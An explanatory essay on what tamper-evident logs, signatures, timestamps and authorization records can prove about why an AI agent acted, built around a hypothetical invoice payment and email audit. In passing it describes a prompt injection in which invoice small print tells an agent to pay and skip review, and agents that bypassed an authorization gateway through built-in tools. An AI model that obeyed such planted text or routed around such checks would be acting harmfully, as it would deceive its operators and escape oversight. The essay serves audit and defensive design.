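# What tamper-evident records can and cannot establish about why an AI agent acted

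## What a tamper-evident record is, and what the question "why" asks

A tamper-evident record is a log designed so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes. Computer scientists worked out the main techniques in the 1990s and 2000s. Several groups now propose using these records as audit trails for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take actions such as reading files, sending email and moving money.

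Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent reads an invoice from a supplier, Northgate, and pays it $4,800. The agent's harness, the software that runs the model and passes its requests to the bank, logs each step. A month later, a reviewer runs the verification program and every check passes. She then asks why the agent paid. She has the invoice, the payment request and the bank's reply, all unaltered, but she may still be unable to answer, partly because the checks prove so little and partly because "why" covers at least three questions.

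### How the seals work

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character almost certainly gives a different one. The Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash algorithm secure if nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. So anyone who kept the hash can later check whether the file has changed, without trusting whoever stored it.

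A digital signature identifies who signed a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signing program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's own text together with the hash of the entry before it. The last hash therefore depends on everything in the log. Here is the payment log as a chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters (the widely used SHA-256 gives 64):

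| Entry | Text | Inputs to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads Northgate's invoice | entry 1 | a41f |
| 2 | Agent pays Northgate $4,800 | a41f and entry 2 | 7c02 |
| 3 | Bank confirms the payment | 7c02 and entry 3 | e95b |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to read $480. The verifier recomputes the hash from a41f and the new text and gets, say, 1d66. The log has 7c02, so the check fails at entry 2. If the editor also replaces 7c02 with 1d66, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because 1d66 and the bank's confirmation do not yield e95b. The log's owner can then replace e95b with a new hash, say 30ba, and no later entry is left to fail. If the entries carry signatures, the owner signs them again with the same key. All of this takes a fraction of a second, and every check then passes even though the log is false.

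This can be detected only with a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by someone the owner cannot force to change it. If an outside auditor received e95b on the day of the payment, it will not match the rewritten log's 30ba. If the owner had signed e95b, the auditor can also prove that the owner vouched for two different histories. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' requests and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. The paper also acknowledges that someone with full control of the database can rewrite all of it, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal the rewrite.

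A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. It can't reveal an edit that the owner made before sending e95b, and the owner can change later entries undetected until the next checkpoint. A good deal therefore depends on how often somebody outside collects the latest hash. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agent logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. None of the four requires an outside checkpoint, so an owner who holds the signing key could still rewrite a log with the top grade undetected. Most agent systems fall far short of that grade. Of the approaches that *Auditable Agents* surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection for their records.

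Long chains are slow to check because the verifier has to go through every link. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: the third entry's, the one that covers the first two entries, and the one that covers the last three. The verifier hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the outcome with the root. Proving that entries have only been added to a log can take even fewer hashes. If the verifier kept the root from when the log had four entries, it needs only one more hash, covering entries five to seven, to compute the new root.

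The saving grows with the size of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a classic hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is among 80 million. Their tree needed 3 KB for the same proof. A tree's root is as good a checkpoint as the last hash of a chain, but neither is useful if the log's owner has the only copy.

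### What the mathematics assumes

All of this rests on a hash function that nobody has broken, which is the least worrying of the assumptions. Keys cause more trouble.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want researchers to submit signed records of their experiments, and they write the guarantee as an inequality. Let R be the record that an observing program made of a run, and let R* and σ* be a record and a signature that a cheat offers in its place. Then

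Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The left side is the probability that a substitute record passes the check. The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash, both practically zero. The bound fails if the cheat has the signing key, because a researcher with the key could attest to anything. Keita and Homan therefore insist that the researcher never hold it. A company that signs its own agent's log does hold the key, so the bound doesn't rule out the company substituting a record.

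They also interpret the inequality as meaning that a false record can pass only if someone breaks the cryptography. Taken literally, that is too strong. In one of the attacks they list, a tampered operating system feeds the observer false readings, so R is false from the start but its signature is valid. The condition R* ≠ R means that the record differs from what the observer wrote down, not necessarily from what happened.

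The verifier must also know whose key it is. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* lists the assurances that a valid signature needs, including the identity of the key pair's owner and that the owner possesses the private key. Arithmetic can't establish either of these, so the verifier relies on a certificate, a contract or some other dealing with the owner. NIST's Digital Signature Standard accordingly treats a signature as evidence, for a third party, that the "claimed signatory" generated it, and NIST's glossary entry *Claimed signatory* defines that party only as the one that "purportedly" did so.

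The caution applies to agents. A valid signature shows that someone, or some program, used the key. A harness that signs its log does so automatically, without a person reading each entry first. An intruder who copies the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signed statement is true. In 2026 the RFC Editor published SCITT, an internet standard for signed statements about software. The standard warns that issuers can make false statements, by accident or on purpose, and that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer".

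### Integrity, authenticity, accuracy, completeness

It helps to have separate words for the things a reader might want from a record.

A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was written or sealed. The $4,800 entry has integrity if its text still produces 7c02 and the chain still ends in the auditor's e95b.

*Authenticity* means that the record comes from the holder of the key or account it names. A contractor with access to the server might add an entry under the harness's name before the day's checkpoint. If nobody changes the entry afterward, it has integrity but is not authentic, because it did not come from the harness. A signature check would catch this unless the contractor had a copy of the harness's key.

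If the bank had refused the payment and a bug had made the harness write "confirmed", the third entry would be unaltered and correctly signed, but wrong. *Accuracy* requires that the events happened as recorded. The error can also be deliberate. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes storing hashes of agents' messages on a blockchain, and notes that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and seal a harmless substitute, which the blockchain would then protect from later changes.

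*Completeness* means that every event of a given kind is in the record. A log can be complete for payments but have gaps for email. Kodathala found a failure of completeness while testing the gateway with two agent harnesses. When the harness's built-in tools for files, web access and system commands were left on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. A decision log at the gateway has no entry for such an action, and no broken link to reveal the omission.

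Designers of sealed logs tend to acknowledge this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for sealed agent logs, explicitly says that completeness is not a goal and that its guarantee covers the events that reach the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that when an audited party chooses which entries to submit, seals on those entries cannot show that it submitted every entry.

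A seal with an outside checkpoint establishes the record's integrity from that checkpoint on, and good custody of the key also establishes its authenticity. For the other two properties, the reviewer needs an independent record, meaning one the audited party does not control. Here, the bank's statement would confirm that $4,800 left the account and would also list a second payment that the harness never logged.

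### From break-ins to public logs

Early designs addressed a narrower threat than a dishonest log owner. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a design for a machine that is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. The design is meant to stop the attacker from reading entries made before the break-in, and from altering or destroying them without detection.

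Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the method. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key. After using the key to authenticate an entry, the logging machine replaces it with its hash and erases the old key. Since nobody can run a hash backward, an attacker who arrives after the hundredth entry finds the key for the next entry but cannot recover the hundred earlier keys. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute every later key and check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey did not promise any protection for entries made after the break-in, when the machine writes "whatever the attacker wants it to write".

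That promise is of limited use when the log's owner is the party under audit, because there may never have been an honest period. Crosby and Wallach started from this harder case, in which the logger is untrusted from the outset and is the log's only author. Each time the logger adds an event, it must sign and publish a new summary of the entire log, and outside auditors collect these summaries as checkpoints. The auditors can demand proof that a particular event is still there and that today's log extends yesterday's. The scheme needs at least one incorruptible auditor, and the audits must take place, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a log that nobody examines is not tamper-evident. The scheme protects events only once they have been correctly inserted, and Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client of the log "could insert garbage".

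Certificate Transparency applied the idea to the public internet. Its logs hold the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. This lets the owner of a website's domain find a bad certificate, but doesn't prevent one from being issued. Laurie and colleagues also note that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Until some outside mechanism can detect this, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

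Two features make Certificate Transparency work better than its cryptography alone would. Domain owners know which certificates they ordered, so they can judge whether an entry is legitimate. Its designers also expect browsers to refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, which gives issuers a strong reason to log everything. The first feature helps with accuracy and the second with completeness. Agent logs mostly have neither. Nobody knows an agent's reasons the way a domain owner knows which certificates she ordered, and a bank will usually carry out a payment whether or not the payer's harness recorded it. SCITT generalizes Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statement, but it explicitly leaves the completeness gap open, since issuers can refuse to register statements or register only some of them.

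### Three questions in "why did it act?"

The reviewer with the Northgate invoice may be asking which person or rule authorized the payment. Kodathala built the gateway to answer this question. Each user's message arrives with a code that can be made only with that user's secret key. The harness must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call, which is the model's request to use a tool. The gateway looks up what that user may do, such as which recipients and file paths she may use, then allows or refuses the call and logs the decision. The reviewer can learn from such a log whose authority the agent was using and whether the policy covered the call.

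She may instead want to know what caused the payment. Here, a cause of an action is a feature of the input, the model or its training whose change would have changed the action. Suppose the invoice had a line of small print telling automated systems to pay at once and skip the usual review, and without that line the agent would have waited for a manager. The line is then a cause of the payment, even though the authorization record shows a genuine user, a permitted recipient and an amount under the limit. Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway does not stop a model from being deceived, and that only the current user's policy restricts an injection that works under that user's own authority.

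The planted text is also only part of the cause. Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and an attack that one model refused could succeed on another. Any account of the cause therefore has to include the model, and a log of what the agent read is not enough.

Brömme warns against inferring from the order of log entries that one event caused another. Linking events by hash shows their order and any dependency the logging system declared between them, but it does not prove causation. For example, a log may show that an agent read an invoice and then paid it, but this does not prove that the agent paid because of the invoice. To learn whether the invoice's small print mattered, someone has to delete it and run the same model again from the same point, which is called a counterfactual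 rerun. A sealed log can help by establishing what that point was.

The reviewer's remaining question might be about motive, the outcome the agent was trying to bring about. The agent may have paid to settle the company's debt to Northgate, to close a ticket because its instructions told it to clear the queue, or to score well on some count of invoices processed. All of these motives fit the three log entries equally well, but they would have led to different actions in situations that did not arise. If a manager had closed the ticket by hand that morning, an agent that wanted closed tickets would have had no reason to pay, while one that wanted the debt settled would still have paid. Formal definitions of intention make this kind of comparison exact.

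Motive and cause are easy to confuse. The small print could have caused the payment whether the agent was trying only to follow whatever its documents told it or to keep suppliers happy. The agent may also have had no real motive, and the model may have produced a payment request because payments usually follow invoices in the text it learned from. In that case, no record could contain the motive the reviewer is looking for.

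She would most like to have the agent's own account, and often she can get something that looks like one. A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts or answers, is called its chain of thought. In the Northgate transcript she might find the sentence "The invoice is due today and the supplier is approved, so I will pay it." This sentence seems to cover permission, cause and motive.

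A seal on the transcript protects that sentence like any other text. If the harness stored it correctly, the record also accurately shows that the model wrote it. But the sentence may still be wrong about why the model made the payment. Reasoning text is faithful if it names the factors that produced the action, and a hash can't check that. The model could have paid because of the small print without ever mentioning it, and the transcript would still pass verification.

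## One log entry, field by field: what it settles about timing and input

The three Northgate entries held only a few words each. Auditors who read many companies' logs need a fixed set of fields, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one for AI agents. Each entry has twelve mandatory fields and up to fifteen optional ones, and a hash chain links the entries in a session.

The Agent Audit Trail is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The current version, 01, is dated August 19, 2026 and expires on February 19, 2027. Its header lists the intended status as "Standards Track", but this is only the author's aim. When Sharif posted the first version in March, the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual draft with no stream and no responsible area director, so no part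 of the IETF had taken it up.

### The fields of one entry

Here is the Northgate payment in this format, with invented values and shortened hashes. The reviewer has the log and the signer's public key, but nothing from the bank or the model's provider.

| Field | Value | What she can check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | purchasing-bot | The recorder used this name | This agent, and no other program, acted |
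| Time | 14:02:25 | The previous entry's time is no later | The recorder's clock |
| Action | Tool call, payment_transfer | The format allows this type of action | The harness made the call |
| Outcome | Success | The format allows this value | The bank paid |
| Input hash | 5be0 | Whether a prompt found later matches | The model received that prompt |
| Output hash | c93a | Whether an output found later matches | The model produced that output |
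| Previous hash | a41f | The previous entry still matches | Nobody rebuilt the whole chain |
| Signature | 88d2 | Someone used a particular key on this text | Who had the key, and whether the text is true |

The entry contains neither Northgate's name nor the $4,800. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log for privacy reasons, and the tool's parameters appear only as a hash. To learn whom the agent paid, the reviewer needs the payment request itself, which the company may have stored elsewhere.

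The identity field names the agent software and another mandatory field gives its version, but the model's name is optional. A log can therefore satisfy the format without identifying the model, even though Kodathala's tests found that one model may refuse an attack that works on another.

The meaning of "success" depends on a mandatory field called the record phase. It means that the action worked if the entry was written afterward, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if the entry was written beforehand. Sharif added this field in August because a log written entirely after the action can't show that a policy check came before it. For high-risk systems, the new version requires an entry before every payment.

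But the recorder also fills in the phase, and that label proves little. In the draft's sample session, an agent transfers £500, and one entry records a call to a sanctions-screening service. The entry is labelled "pre-execution", but it also gives the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call had finished. The entry would still pass the draft's validation rules, which check whether the label suits the type of action.

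The signature is optional, and none of the six sample entries has one, so only an outside checkpoint would expose a rebuilt chain. The last entry of a session is weaker still because no later entry contains its hash. It holds a session hash, computed from the hashes of all the entries before it. Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system, where it would serve as a checkpoint if someone outside the company ran the system. Sharif also prefers a recorder separate from the agent, which helps only if that recorder logs events accurately.

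### Dating an entry

Sharif prohibits backdated timestamps, but a verifier can check only that the times never run backward. If the harness's clock is an hour slow, the log's times will be off by an hour and still pass that check. Sharif acknowledges that an agent that controls its own clock could manipulate the times, and suggests comparing them with the times that tool servers report.

The timestamp is also supposed to give the time of the event, which can differ from the time of writing. In the sample session, the payment entry is timestamped 14:00:00.320 and has a duration of 890 milliseconds. According to its label, the recorder wrote it after the payment finished, so the recorder can't have written it before 14:00:01.210.

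Someone other than the log's owner can supply better evidence of when an entry existed. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, set out to produce dates that even a dishonest time-stamping service could not falsify. A client sends the service a hash of a document, which keeps the document private. For the nth request, the service signs a certificate:

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n), where L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1}))

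Here t_n is the time, id_n identifies the client and y_n is the document's hash. The linking part, L_n, repeats the details of the previous request and adds a hash, H, of the previous linking part. Once the next request arrives, the service also gives the client the next client's identity.

These links stop the service from postdating a document. A certificate for next Tuesday would have to include details of the requests just before it, which don't exist yet. Backdating fails because other clients already hold the certificates issued after the earlier date, and those don't contain the document's hash. A skeptic can ask the neighboring clients for their certificates and follow the chain in either direction. Haber and Stornetta concede that one fraud remains possible, a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The links also place a document only between the requests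 on either side of it, so dates are less precise when the service receives few requests.

The common method today is simpler and relies on trust in the time-stamping service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001; RFC 3161) describes a time-stamping authority that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The signed result, called a token, is evidence that the data existed before that time. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

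The Agent Audit Trail has an optional field for such a token. Sharif overstates what the token establishes by describing it as independent proof of when a record was created. It shows only the latest time the record could have been created, since a file can sit on a disk for a year before anyone sends its hash to the authority. The draft also doesn't define which bytes the token must cover, and the token can't cover an entry that already contains it.

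Establishing the earliest time an entry could have been written requires a different method. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a document can be shown to come after a given moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. The draft's random "nonce" field helps detect replayed entries, but it doesn't establish an earliest time because the number comes from the recorder, which could have chosen it last week, rather than from an outside source.

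Suppose a public service issues a new random number every minute, and the harness copies the latest one into the Northgate entry:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The public service issues its number |
| 14:02:25 | Time that the harness writes in the entry, which includes the number |
| 14:02:40 | The time-stamping authority signs a token for the entry's hash |

Nobody knew the number before 14:02:00, and the authority had the entry's hash by 14:02:40, so the harness must have finished the entry between those times. This 40-second window is subject to the authority's one-second accuracy but doesn't depend on the harness's clock.

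The bracket around the entry doesn't establish when the payment was made, or whether it was made at all. The bank's statement might show that the money left at 11:47 that morning, more than two hours before the harness wrote the entry. It might instead show a payment at 16:30, or none. The bracket would be equally sound in each case. Haber and Stornetta likewise distinguished between when a document is stamped and when it is created, and concluded that a stamp is generally evidence only against backdating.

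They also described an exception for cases where the stamping is part of the event. A telephone switch, for example, could require information from the previous call before connecting the next. A payment could work similarly. If the payment request contained the 14:02:00 number and the bank kept the request, the bank must have received it after 14:02:00. If the bank's reply contained an unpredictable confirmation code, and the entry included that code, the bank must have replied before 14:02:40. The 40 seconds would then cover the exchange with the bank as well as the entry, if the bank was honest about what it received and sent.

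The same technique can show that approval came before payment. In Sharif's sample session, the approval and the payment are 10 milliseconds apart. Tokens accurate to one second can't show which came first, and Sharif estimates that each request for a token takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. But if the payment request included the approval entry's hash, that entry must have existed before the request, whatever any clock showed.

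A log doesn't need a token for every entry. Because of the chain, a token for one entry also gives a latest time for all the entries before it, and an unpredictable number in one entry gives an earliest time for all those after it. An unpredictable number in the first entry and a token for the session hash would give both an earliest and a latest time for everything between them.

Time-stamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. Bayer and colleagues point out that if a document and its signature were time-stamped before the theft, the signature is still good evidence, because only the legitimate holder could have made it at that time. Without the time-stamp, the reviewer can't tell whether the legitimate holder signed before the theft or the thief signed afterward.

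### What an input hash can confirm

If someone later produces a prompt and claims that the agent received it, the reviewer can hash the prompt and compare the result with the input hash, 5be0. If they match, this is the prompt whose hash the harness recorded. With a checkpoint from the day of the payment, she can also rule out that the company replaced the hash afterward.

But she needs exactly the same bytes, and she can't tell from a mismatch whether the difference is an extra space or a forged invoice. Sharif defines the field as the hash of "the input provided to the agent for this action" but doesn't specify what counts as input. One company might hash all the text sent to the model, including its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the invoice. Another might hash only the employee's request to clear the day's invoices. In the second case, the reviewer could confirm the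 request and learn nothing about the small-print instruction for automated systems to skip the review.

If the company has lost the prompt, a reviewer can't recover it from the hash unless the data is short or predictable. If she knows the format of the payment request and everything in it except the amount, she can hash a version for each whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and find the match in well under a second. An outsider with the log could do the same, so hashing protects privacy less than it seems to.

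If a text is lost, its hash is weak evidence that the text ever existed. Sharif's sample session has a field for the hash of the agent's reasoning. The sixteen characters shown there are the start of the SHA-256 hash of the single character "1". This is obviously a placeholder, which is harmless in a specification. But a real harness could put the same value in every entry, or 64 random characters, and the chain would still verify. Only someone who has the reasoning text can tell that the hash is wrong.

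Under the draft, when privacy law requires a company to erase an entry, the company replaces it with a "tombstone" that contains the original's hash, so that a validator can accept the broken link. The tombstone may also keep a hash of the full content. Sharif believes this hash can prove that the erased content existed, but it can do so only for someone who still has a copy. Everyone else learns that the company removed an entry and has to trust the company about the reason.

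Even with the complete prompt and a matching hash, the reviewer can't tell which part of the prompt influenced the model. The hash covers the due date, the supplier's name and the small print as one string. A counterfactual rerun can separate their effects, and the matching hash ensures that the rerun starts from the right text.

### Tying the output to a model

A rerun also requires the right model. A model name in a log is only what the recorder wrote down, and the provider could have served a cheaper or altered model under that name. There are two ways to link an output to a model more firmly.

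The first is hardware attestation. Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can then hash the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and sign that hash together with the hashes of each input and output. A verifier who knows the expected hashes can check which program and weights produced the output. In a separate Internet-Draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) include attestation as an optional source of evidence about where a record came from. They consider an agent's log of itself useful, but not enough to give a third party proof the agent's operator can't later deny.

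On 2025 and 2026 hardware, attestation typically slows a large model by only a few percent, though some workloads slow down more. It is most vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In 2025, several academic teams defeated the protection by attaching inexpensive equipment to servers' memory, and some extracted signing keys that would let an attacker forge attestations. The company under audit could be well placed to try this, because it may own the server or rent it from a friendly supplier.

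The second way is a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model). The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash. After running the model, it computes a proof that those weights, applied to this input, give this output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. In 2025 and 2026, a proof generally took thousands of times as much computing as the run itself, or more, so demonstrations used models much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents. Many of these systems also simplify the model's arithmetic first, so the proof applies to the simplified version.

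Both methods can establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that this was the only run. A harness could run the model ten times, act on the answer its owner preferred and present only the proof for that run. Neither method shows which part of the input affected the output.

### What European law requires

Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail as a way to comply with the record-keeping requirements in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. The article (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) applies only to high-risk AI systems, which must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping the organizations that use it to monitor its operation.

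Article 12 has more specific rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist presents these four items as general requirements. The draft also lists a duty to follow recognized standards under Article 12, but the article contains no such duty.

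Article 12 leaves the companies to decide most of the questions in this section. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures, outside time-stamps or independent recorders, so an ordinary editable log could satisfy its wording. It also doesn't require a record of the model's reasoning. It may not apply to the Northgate agent at all, because the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, don't include paying suppliers.

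The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, citing delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Many vendors' pages still give the old date, as does Sharif's draft, which came out almost four weeks after the amendment was published on July 24.

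Standards bodies are working on the details that the article omits. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, when Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was finished. Sharif describes the international standard as one on life cycle processes, but StandICT.eu lists its title as *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft's clause on protecting logs could still change before the standard is final.

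## The March emails: checking whether a person authorized each action

In Sharif's sample session, the same recorder writes down both the approval and the payment, so an outside reviewer learns of the approval only from the party that needed it. To check that a person authorized an action, the reviewer needs a record from someone else. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues work out which records would be enough, using the case of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. They invented the case and its records for teaching, and ran no agent. The case can show what follows from a given set of records, but not how often real firms keep them. They also have not tested how well auditors could apply the method.

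### Making the claim checkable

The firm's agent reads a folder of documents on one matter, summarizes them and emails documents to people. The firm's sentence leaves open which emails it covers, what counts as approval and where an auditor should look. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things, which the parties must fix before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise the firm could read its logs first and then settle on a meaning of "approves" that fits them. Here is the claim with all four:

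| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: an email with an attachment may leave the firm only under a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved beforehand |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, March 1–31, 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
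| Decision rule | Contradicted, supported or undecidable, as defined below |

A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a program separate from the agent. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which computes its own hash of each attachment.

Under the decision rule, the claim is contradicted if the records establish that an email in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and every one of those emails complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

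The new claim is narrower than the firm's sentence. P-7 would not apply if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email with no attachment. P-7 also lets a person approve several documents for the same recipient with one grant.

The definition comes from financial auditing and related work. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, generally lets a practitioner accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria are suitable and she expects to obtain the evidence. It also tells her to consider materiality, meaning whether an error is large enough to matter. Zhao and colleagues leave materiality out, and a claim about "every" email fails if there is a single exception.

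### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, even though the task involves just one outside lawyer. The settings show only what the agent could do, so the auditor cannot determine whether the March claim about what it did is true.

Each of the other four states concerns one email:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log |
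|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent under grant g-5531 | Alvarez approved g-5531 for this recipient and hash | Delivered; the hash matches |
| tx-23 | Sent to press@example.net; Alvarez confirmed in the chat window | No grant that covers it | Delivered; the hash matches |
| tx-31 | Sent; no grant named | Lost for that hour | Delivered |
| Fourth email | No entry | No grant that matches | Delivered from the agent's account |

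In State B, the server logged Alvarez's approval of tx-19 at 10:02:11 on March 4, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15. All three logs show the same recipient and hash, and the grant was valid at the time. This email met P-7. To establish the March claim, the auditor must still match every other delivery.

**State C.** No grant covers email tx-23, so it violated P-7, and this one violation contradicts the March claim. This verdict holds only if the grant log is complete for the entire period in which someone could have issued a covering grant. P-7 allows approval in advance, so that period could begin well before March 6, when the agent sent the email.

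Zhao and colleagues conclude only that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account. This verdict doesn't rule out that someone wanted the email sent. A person may well have approved it in the everyday sense of the firm's sentence. The logs also contain no reason for the agent to write to a press address.

**State D.** The agent's log lists no grant for tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The verdict is undecidable because a grant may have existed and disappeared with the log. *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, proves more generally that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, no number of other entries can settle whether the agent complied.

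Software can detect missing fields in a record but has trouble detecting fields with useless contents. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 defective variants of three invented decision records and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope fields were empty.

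The decision rule is lenient toward firms that lose records. If the server's log for the afternoon of March 6 had also disappeared, tx-23, the firm's only contradiction, would have been undecidable too. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to report a lost log as a separate failing. They leave it as a discussion question who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information.

**State E.** The agent's log has a valid hash chain and valid signatures, but it lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The server has no grant for the fourth, so the agent broke the policy if it sent that email. But a person may have sent it from the same account. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected, shows who sent it.

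Financial auditors have a standard test for such omissions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains to its exam candidates that an auditor checks whether a sales ledger is complete by picking customer orders and looking for the matching ledger entries. Working in the other direction, from ledger entries to the dispatch notes and customer orders behind them, checks that the recorded sales happened. Here, an auditor would find the fourth email only by starting from the gateway's log, because the three emails in the agent's log all appear in the gateway's log too.

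### Why a click is not a grant

The verdict on tx-23 depends on treating Alvarez's click in the chat window as less than a grant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft about an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), makes this distinction. It has more standing than Sharif's draft because an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September 2026, although that version is also still a draft.

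AIMS uses OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. The agent sends the user to the authorization server, usually in a web browser. The user signs in and approves the access there, so the agent never handles the user's password. The server then gives the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for a token, which it presents when it acts. Because the approval takes place on the server, the agent's harness can't create an approval by writing a log entry.

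An agent can also use OAuth to get a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. P-7 excludes these grants, so the auditor has to check who approved a grant as well as whether the token was valid.

The click in the chat window happened in software run by the agent's own team, and the agent's log is the only record of it. A bug, an automatic-approval setting or an intruder could produce the same entry without anyone clicking. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be linked to a grant from the authorization server. The server could send a notification to Alvarez's phone and record the answer itself. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't suit confirmations in the middle of a task and may need more design work.

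The grant must also be specific. If Alvarez had approved a grant on March 4 that let the agent send any email that week, it would have covered the email to the press two days later. If the grant had named only the recipient, the agent could have attached any file in the folder. If the grant includes the attachment's hash, it no longer covers the file after even one word is changed.

This requirement comes from P-7, because AIMS leaves such policies to each organization. The draft's minimum audit fields include the agent, the user, the tool, the action requested and the server's decision, but not details such as the recipient or the attachment. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum and still show only that the server allowed the agent to send some email.

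### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues then prove that some verdicts are impossible without certain records. They call one possible history of the period, including its records, a world. In symbols, let R(w) be the records that the auditor's decision rule reads in world w, and let V(R(w)) be its verdict. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true, and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false. Their lemma is:

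If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)) = undecidable.

The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves only "undecidable".

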